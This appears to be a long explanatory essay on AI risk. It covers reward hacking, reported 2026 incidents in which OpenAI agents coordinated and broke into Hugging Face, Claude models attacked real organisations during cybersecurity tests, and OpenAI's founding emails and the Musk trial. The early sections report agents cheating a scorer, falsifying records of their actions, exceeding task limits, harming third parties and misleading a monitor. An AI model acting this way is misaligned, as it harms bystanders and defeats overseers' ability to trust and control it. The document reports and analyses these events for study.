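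Clark and Amodei called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a game, but thought it pointed to a general difficulty. Designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. Clark and Amodei suggested having agents imitate human players, training agents on many similar games, or having agents learn human preferences from people's judgments of their behaviour.

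Amodei had been discussing AI risk with Altman by early 2015, so the boat illustrated a concern he already had. It could still persuade other people, because a burning boat going round in circles is easier to understand than a general remark about fitness functions.

### Cheating in the training of language models

Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series learn first from text and then, through reinforcement learning, from practice tasks that engineers call environments. If the scoring of these tasks is faulty, a model can cheat, as the boat did with the targets.

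Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several failures that its engineers had found before that summer's break-ins. Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to reward hack, which they did not detect until late in training. In February 2026 they discarded three days of training on a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had begun to write notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to add excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty.

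By that spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for faults such as broken tasks and openings for cheating. Some faulty environments stayed in training because human reviewers had dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms. The episode shows that engineers knew about reward hacking in their most advanced models months before the public did, although it hurt no one outside the company.

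### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion five days earlier without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI had been running a cybersecurity test in which each agent had to exploit a particular software weakness and bring back hidden data, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

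The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from another research group, Redwood Research, to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face.

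METR inferred the motive from the agents' chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Many agents had an impossible task, because the weakness assigned to them could not produce the flag. The group soon worked out the flags another way, but it expected an automated scorer to read each agent's record and reject any flag obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face more to find clues about how the scorer worked than to steal answers.

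The agents were trying to evade a check that OpenAI had never turned on. They could have earned a full score by submitting the flags they already had.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but agrees that they were cheating to pass the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. During a training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to find hidden files or scoring code had become more common, and the training had then reinforced them. OpenAI illustrated the history of the problem with the boat from 2016.

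Circling raised the boat's score, so a better scoring rule would have stopped it. The agents of 2026, by contrast, gained nothing from attacking Hugging Face. They came to the test with a habit of cheating and tried to cheat a scorer that existed only in their reasoning, so correcting the real scorer would not have helped. An engineer would have to remove the habit in training or prevent the agents from acting on it.

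Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been active for some hours before it began, more than 90 per cent took part. A few refused, and one called the others' conduct "clearly unethical". Some agents also learned to falsify parts of the records of their actions. In the cases METR saw, when agents reasoned about falsification, it was always to trick the automated scorer, never people.

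METR had unusually good access for an outsider, but there are reasons to treat its findings as provisional. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. There was too much material to read in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that its analysis often favored the agents it was reading about. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. The numbers of agents and messages seem reliable. The account of the agents' motives relies on their written reasoning, which may be incomplete, but their conduct is consistent with that account.

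OpenAI also missed an early warning. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving one another messages, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what this meant. The company's monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover the tests. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

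### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covered six runs, about one in every 23,500. A fourth incident came to light in August, and Anthropic included it in a longer assessment in September. In all four, a Claude model was asked to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

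Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another organisation's systems but stopped when it concluded that the systems were real. In the fourth case, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

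Two of the three organisations affected in the first group had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time, so the disclosure is hard to explain as pure self-interest, though OpenAI's announcement had made disclosing much easier.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation because people had told them so. The September assessment withdrew much of this. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies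 of the model, shown individual results from the incident without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, a fault it called biased reasoning. It called the second fault recklessness, meaning a readiness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. The unreleased model's decision to stop was less reassuring than it first looked, because the model continued the attack in most reruns.

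The incidents are more like the broken vase than the boat. The models were trying to do the assigned exercise, and they harmed bystanders whom the exercise did not mention. None of the models worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. However, Anthropic was judging its own products, and by September it had arranged for METR to investigate independently.

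Other organisations reported similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions a comparable report from Meta and 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded in its own tests. Most of these actions involved Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. One company's carelessness cannot explain all these incidents, although several of the companies tested their models in similar ways.

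### How insiders reacted

In a restrained first statement, Altman called the break-in "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "indicative of the times we are in" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Altman later spoke more personally on a podcast, calling it "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident" and the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", according to Forkast. He also said there that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

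More than eleven years before the break-in, Altman had already described machines that do harm in pursuit of some other goal. By his own account, the break-in changed how strongly he felt about this idea. Persuasion can work this way on people who already accept an argument, and someone looking only for dramatic conversions would miss it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. Those rules already committed it to pausing development at that level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it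 paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause is therefore only partly evidence that the incident changed anyone's mind, because OpenAI was also keeping an earlier commitment.

Anthropic briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests and paused those run by outside partners for longer. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work earlier in the year, so the July incidents sped up a change that was already under way.

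OpenAI's new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline sent questions to a public chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in under three months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that this was the first such escape the company had reported since it tightened security in August. By then, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before the first pause, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

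Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the company's record in an interview with MIT Technology Review. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he called the hacks accidents and traced the known escapes to one cluster of activity in May and June that involved a few models and flawed procedures OpenAI had since dropped. He also said that OpenAI now monitored all training runs and had moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing resources away from training. The escape of 20 September falls outside that period, which weakens the suggestion that only old procedures were to blame.

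Other insiders were more alarmed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that racing ahead "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has understood the stakes. In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he calls for "extreme caution" and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in favour of an international way to slow development. An unnamed source told Axios of "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers", but this single remark does not show how many of those researchers had been unconcerned before.

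These reactions could also have served the companies. Announcing that agents defeated a company's defences also advertises how capable they are, and a call for the whole industry to slow down would restrain competitors. digit.fyi quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", which would put it at a greater disadvantage than an industry-wide slowdown. The pauses delayed its research while rivals could continue, although only OpenAI knows how much this set it back. Commercial interest explains the wording of the statements better than it explains the decision to stop training.

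### From a cheated test to a catastrophe

Sceptics can answer that none of this comes close to a catastrophe. The boat was in a video game. In 2026 the companies had told their models to hack, switched off the usual safeguards and, in Anthropic's case, left access open. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos described the OpenAI case as "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure, that long-established security principles still decide the outcome.

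The companies' experiments partly support him. OpenAI found that its main model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use. Anthropic reported that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked most of the behaviour. Better containment would probably have prevented all of these intrusions.

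It would not have changed what the models tended to do once they had the chance. Engineers can strengthen containment, but they then depend on it holding against agents that get better at finding gaps, and the escape of 20 September showed how soon repaired containment can fail. Anthropic's first explanation in July was close to McKerchar's, but the company gave up much of it after studying the models more closely. That change carries some weight, because a company has good reason to prefer blaming a misconfigured test to blaming a flawed product.

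Anthropic also tested whether learning to cheat leads to worse behaviour by training a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating, then placing it in simulated situations modelled partly on the summer's incidents. According to Anthropic, the model broke out of its simulated enclosure, attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model did nothing as bad, and neither did several of the company's public models. The experiment suggests that a habit learned from small cheats, like the boat's in 2016, can spread to far more dangerous conduct, but a single experiment in simulation cannot show how often such training leads to harm in the world.

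The Hugging Face records also bear on the disagreement between Altman and LeCun. The agents collected passwords and took administrative control without being asked, because these might help with the test. That is close to what Altman expected of a system pursuing some other goal. Self-preservation was much less evident. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something. When Hugging Face shut them out, some of those still running noted that their access no longer worked and waited. LeCun was right that a survival instinct does not come automatically, but the agents did a good deal of damage without one.

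To argue from these incidents to human extinction, one must also show that the fault would persist in much more capable systems, that those systems would gain access to things that matter far more than a scorer, and that people would be unable to stop them. The evidence that the fault would persist is considerable but mixed. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's written reasoning had led an automatic monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake, so a fault in a model can weaken the tools meant to catch it.

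The events of July 2026 are mildly reassuring about whether people could stop such a system, but less reassuring about how well they supervised it. Hugging Face cut the agents off, and OpenAI shut down the test when it understood what was happening. But OpenAI did not notice for more than a week, during which the agents gained administrative control of one of its own research clusters. METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

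## What private emails and court testimony show about the founding of OpenAI

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both warned about AI in public before they launched OpenAI in December 2015. Their private emails are better evidence of their motives than those warnings. The emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, accusing them of betraying a promise to run the laboratory as a nonprofit for the good of humanity.

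OpenAI published some of the emails on its blog in 2024, and the court released more. The trial in April and May 2026 added hundreds of exhibits. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts much of the founders' correspondence in order, and The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes the trial exhibits one by one.

Each side picked documents that helped its case. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) begins with an email of 20 November 2015, in which Musk wrote that the planned structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. The Verge summarises another exchange from that month, in which Musk proposed an independent nonprofit. Anyone who read only OpenAI's post would think he had wanted a company from the start.

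The founders also kept some subjects out of writing. In February 2018 Musk's associate Shivon Zilis urged him to find a way to slow down Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk doubted that he could, and answered that it was "best to talk by phone", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. That December Altman told Musk he would rather not put fundraising or hardware plans in an email. So although the emails are good evidence of what the founders said to one another, a subject's absence from them is poor evidence that the founders never discussed it.

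### Altman's proposal

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up funder he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would get start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied the same evening that this was "probably worth a conversation".

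In the email, Altman's stated reason for acting was that Google might develop AI first. He did not mention accidents, but he had described that danger on his blog a few months earlier and had no need to explain it to Musk.

On 24 June Altman was more explicit, proposing that the laboratory try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was unclear. Altman therefore wanted to spread the benefits of AI widely but leave control of it with a handful of technology entrepreneurs. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

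In October, Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" before the laboratory released anything dangerous. On 20 November he said the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. The wording covers both accidents and misuse. Altman drafted the rule in private, and it could have stopped his own laboratory from releasing its work, which suggests that he cared about safety for more than publicity. However, he was also asking Musk, the best-known rich man who feared AI, for money, and promising such a rule may have helped. Musk's reply discussed the corporate structure and staff pay but not the rule.

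Musk's emails from the same month show his own concern about AI. He worried about taking time from his other companies, but wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He suggested the name Freemind, to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

On 22 November Musk told Brockman to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion instead of $100 million, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He said they needed the larger figure to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI figures reported by Fortune (2024). The $1 billion figure was meant to impress recruits and rivals, so it is weak evidence of how much anyone thought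 safety research would cost.

### Recruiting with a mission

Three days before the launch, Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract top talent. In his draft, Musk admitted that the pay would be low compared with other offers. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the new staff "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He also said the recruits were telling him that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

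Brockman wrote in February 2016 that founding staff were earning $275,000, plus a small share in Y Combinator's start-ups. One candidate he wanted was getting $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock. Some of the engineers who joined were giving up a lot of money, which suggests that the mission mattered to them, though the chance to work with colleagues they admired may have mattered too. OpenAI was advertising a moral purpose and hiring the people it appealed to, so it seems to have selected engineers who already cared about that purpose more than it persuaded others to care.

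The founders understood how useful that purpose was. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI had to put more effort into the problem of controlling AI, rather than settle for the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Brockman saw no conflict between believing this and using it to recruit. Concern about AI risk did benefit OpenAI, as the self-interest explanation holds, but this email does not suggest that he was pretending.

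### A rival's warning about open release

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded a critical email to his co-founders. The sender had seen them praising open-source AI in interviews, and objected that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. A trial exhibit listed by The Verge identifies the sender as Hassabis. His name is redacted in the collected emails, which makes him look like an outside critic. He had a business reason to dislike a rival that gave its research away, but that does not make his objection wrong.

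Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, summarised the argument for the others. It concerned a "hard takeoff", his term for AI improving very suddenly. If that happened and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything OpenAI did would allow someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe one.

Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, that the "open" in its name meant sharing the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes" in the short and possibly the medium term. Musk agreed, answering "Yup".

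OpenAI soon made part of this public. In March, Brockman drafted an answer to a *Wired* fact-checker saying that giving research away was best in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. He didn't mention recruiting as a reason for publishing. The founders were therefore fairly candid about their reservations, but less so about why they were publishing in the meantime.

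The exchange also shows that fear of accidents and fear of a rival's power can justify opposite policies. Someone afraid that one company will control AI has reason to publish, so that others can keep up. But publishing also increases the number of people who could build an unsafe system.

### Fear of DeepMind

Musk's strongest language in these emails is about DeepMind. On 19 February 2016 he guessed that its chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. Sutskever answered that the field still lacked key ideas. Three days later, replying to Brockman's questions about salaries, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told Brockman to pay whatever it took to hire the best people.

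The fear in these emails is about what DeepMind would do with a system that worked. They contain almost no argument that its engineers would be careless, and there was evidence to the contrary. Shane Legg had been talking to job applicants about the risks for years, and all three DeepMind founders had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. Musk did connect the two dangers in April 2016, after a journalist asked him about Mark Zuckerberg's dismissal of his fears. He wrote to an aide that Microsoft's recent chatbot had shown how fast AI could turn "incredibly negative", that the wise course was caution and a wide distribution of power, and that this was "why we created OpenAI".

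Competition soon put pressure on OpenAI's safeguards. By December 2016 Musk was telling colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake because it lacked urgency. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year, more than eight times as many graphics processors (the chips used for training) and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He described these as requirements for building safe AGI, though nearly all of them concerned building it quickly.

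### Who would control AGI

In the summer of 2017, the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and initial control of the company. On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman sent him and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they argued, it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

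They were just as critical of Altman, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they asked him. They also blamed themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years keep them from raising the question of control. They compared this to AI experts ignoring safety because they did not really believe they would build AGI.

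This email is probably the best evidence in the collection that some of the founders meant what they said. Sutskever and Brockman didn't write it for publicity, and they risked losing both of their partners by sending it. They nearly did lose them. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. But the two men feared the concentration of power, and only their comparison with complacent experts concerns accidents.

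Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later, OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control that capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake was worth about $30 billion. He testified that the mission had always come first, but the trial also brought out journal notes on how he might make a billion dollars, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

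One message suggests that some OpenAI engineers became worried about AI because of their own results. In April 2018, after talking to Altman, Zilis told Musk that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had improved sharply, and that this was apparently making people inside the company worry that AGI was closer than they had thought. Her account is second-hand and doesn't name any of these people.

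### The race argument

Altman's first email contains the core of the race argument, which says that careful people should build dangerous AI because others will build it anyway. He stated only that AI was coming and that someone other than Google should be first. For the conclusion to follow, the argument needs several more premises:

- Somebody will build AGI whatever any one group decides.
- Whoever builds it first will have great influence over what happens next.
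- The likely winner would handle it worse than we would.
- We have a real chance of winning, or of making the winner behave better.
- Our joining will not make everyone hurry so much that the extra danger cancels the benefit.
- Therefore we should build it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a safer laboratory could still raise the overall risk by joining the race. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if Google builds AGI and 10 per cent if OpenAI does, and OpenAI has a 30 per cent chance of winning. By joining, OpenAI lowers the overall risk from 20 per cent to 17 (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 20). But if competition makes both laboratories cut corners, and this adds five percentage points whoever wins, the overall risk becomes 22 per cent and OpenAI should have stayed out. In general, joining helps only if p × d is greater than s, where p is the newcomer's chance of winning,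 d is how much safer it is than its rival, and s is the risk that racing adds. Here p × d is three percentage points, so joining helps only if racing adds less than that.

The emails include Musk's view on p. In January 2018 he thought OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure" relative to Google, and that December he put its chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at zero per cent. If he was right, joining the race could reduce the risk only by influencing Google. The success of ChatGPT later showed that he was badly wrong about OpenAI's prospects. The founders said much less about d, and none of them tried to estimate s.

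OpenAI's founders knew that racing was dangerous. The charter that OpenAI published in April 2018 promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was sensible, but OpenAI would decide which rivals deserved help, and its founders already suspected the leading rival of wanting a dictatorship. If every laboratory distrusts the others in this way, none of them ever has to stop competing. The charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge, because safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

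Critics say that the argument produced the competition its proponents feared. Stuart Russell, testifying for Musk at $5,000 an hour, said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes companies founded on safety and the public good giving way to "an arms race for market share". Musk's emails show the same reasoning leading him to plan a second competitor to Google. In November 2018 he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that OpenAI could not be an effective counterweight to Google and that he would try to create one through Tesla instead. In 2023 he also founded xAI.

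The defence of founding OpenAI is that Google was already far ahead. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI, with nothing to balance it. Google's DeepMind was five years older than OpenAI and would not have stopped if OpenAI's founders had stayed out. A newcomer could also do good without winning, by publishing safety research or, as Brockman hoped, by keeping the others honest. But the claim that staying out would have left AI to less careful builders needs evidence that they were less careful, and the emails offer little such evidence about DeepMind.

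The argument for a second laboratory is stronger if the danger is concentrated power than if it is accidents. A second laboratory weakens a monopoly even if it never takes the lead. Brockman made this point in his notes for *Wired*, where he argued that many AI agents of similar ability could keep one bad actor in check. But those agents would not keep a badly designed system from failing, and two laboratories in a hurry have more opportunities to build one. Nobody can know how fast Google would have moved after 2015 without OpenAI. The bidding for researchers shows that OpenAI increased competition for talent from its first day. This gives the critics some support, though higher salaries do not by themselves make AI less safe.

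### Musk's quarrel with Larry Page

At the trial, Musk gave a reason to distrust Google on safety, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). He said he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) places the conversation in 2015.

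If Page meant it, Musk had good reason not to want him in charge of AGI. But this is Musk's account of a private conversation, given more than ten years later in a lawsuit where it helped him. The emails also complicate the claim about OpenAI's origin, since Altman proposed a laboratory in May 2015. The two men had talked before then, so the quarrel may still have made Musk receptive. Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him only after he recruited Sutskever from Google, so rivalry over staff ended the friendship.

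William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, tried to show that Musk worried about AGI mostly when somebody else controlled it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Savitt did not dispute that AGI might be dangerous. Musk testified that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it from people who wanted to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI was a for-profit company. The 2017 negotiations partly support Savitt's argument, since Musk had been willing to accept a for-profit OpenAI if he controlled it. But they do not show that his fear was invented, because a person can sincerely think AI is dangerous and also think he is the only one who can be trusted to control it.

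### The "jackass" for safety

Joshua Achiam, who joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and later became its chief futurist, described the 2018 meeting at which Musk explained his departure to 50 or 60 employees. Musk said he wanted to move towards AGI faster than OpenAI was, Local News Matters reports. Several safety staff asked what would happen if he started a race. Achiam told him a race would be an "unsafe proposition" because too much about AGI was unknown, and Musk called him a jackass.

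Musk denied this but said he might have told someone, "Don't be a jackass," according to The Verge (2026). Achiam had reasons to favour his employer, including OpenAI shares worth more than $10 million. But his colleagues had given him a small trophy of a donkey's rear end, inscribed "never stop being a jackass for safety". *OpenAI Brings Its Ass to Court* names Dario Amodei as one of the two people who presented it. The trophy was made at the time, so it is better evidence than anyone's memory eight years later, and it suggests that Achiam's version is close to what happened.

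The episode also shows that by 2018 some employees were willing to tell OpenAI's most famous backer, in front of everyone, that racing was reckless. They were objecting to a new competitor, though OpenAI had itself been trying since its founding to overtake DeepMind.

### The verdict

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and would not let Russell tell the jury about human extinction. With the jury out of the room, she also remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field "despite these risks" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*).

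On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they thought he had known of the alleged conduct for more than three years when he filed. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, including the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises.

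The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether Musk's donations had legally bound it to one. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Savitt told reporters that the verdict confirmed the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury had not ruled on that claim.

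## The companies and safety teams that worried engineers set up

DeepMind's founders tried to make safety part of their laboratory's structure when they sold the company to Google, almost two years before OpenAI's founders tried the same. Other worried engineers later started their own companies and research groups. Records of who founded these organisations, what they promised and how many staff stayed are often more revealing than the founders' speeches, because anyone can compare a promise with its outcome.

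### DeepMind's oversight board

Shane Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London, and they founded DeepMind the next year with Hassabis's childhood friend Mustafa Suleyman, according to Time. DeepMind was one of the first companies that set out to build AGI, and its founders looked for money among people who already took AGI seriously. *Book Review*, a blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, recounts that Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit to look for seed funding. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, part of the circle that first worried about AGI, ran that conference. Peter Thiel, one of the institute's donors, became an early investor in DeepMind.

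Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, where Mallaby is a senior fellow. His book is therefore a good guide to what Hassabis thought he was doing, but Hassabis had a stake in how it described his dealings with Google.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board for the technology. Suleyman had been the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press for one, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography. Hassabis later said that the terms also kept DeepMind's technology out of military and intelligence work. In 2019 *The Economist*'s sister magazine *1843* reported that a further agreement, signed before the sale, would put any AGI that DeepMind created under the board's control. If so,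 the founders had bargained for a say over what could be their most valuable creation, which went beyond what good publicity required.

They gained little from this. Google never published the board's membership. Musk hosted its first meeting at SpaceX in 2015, and it seems never to have met again. DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use among their proposals. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021.

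Hassabis told his staff on a video call that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Its members included Suleyman, who had by then moved from DeepMind to Google, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer (Fudzilla, 2021). Such a board can catch a careless project, but it cannot restrain Google, as the original condition was meant to do. DeepMind's founders set that condition when other buyers wanted the company, but by 2021 they depended on Google's money and computers and had nothing left to bargain with.

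The safety research outlasted the board. Legg has led a technical AGI safety team at DeepMind, and in 2023 he told Time there was a 70 per cent chance that he and others would solve the central problem by 2028. He thought pessimists had overlooked how much progress researchers had made on getting AI systems to understand human values. Much of that progress came from a method he had helped to develop.

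### Learning from human preferences

The boat that went round in circles had followed its scoring formula exactly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid using such a formula by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. The paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as sources of the concern that motivated it. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg worked at DeepMind, so the two laboratories were cooperating on safety while Musk and his OpenAI co-founders feared that DeepMind would create a dictatorship. The remaining author, Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei.

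Nobody knows how to write a formula for scrambling an egg well, though most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg. In principle a person could watch a robot and score everything it does. But reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and no one can watch that much. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network, the reward predictor, to imitate the person's judgment. Three processes run at the same time:

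1. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The program selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. Training adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the comparisons made so far, and the agent goes on practising with the revised rewards.

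The predictor assigns a number to each moment of a clip, and these numbers add up to a total. If clip A has the total a and clip B the total b, the predicted probability that the person will prefer A is

P(A) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

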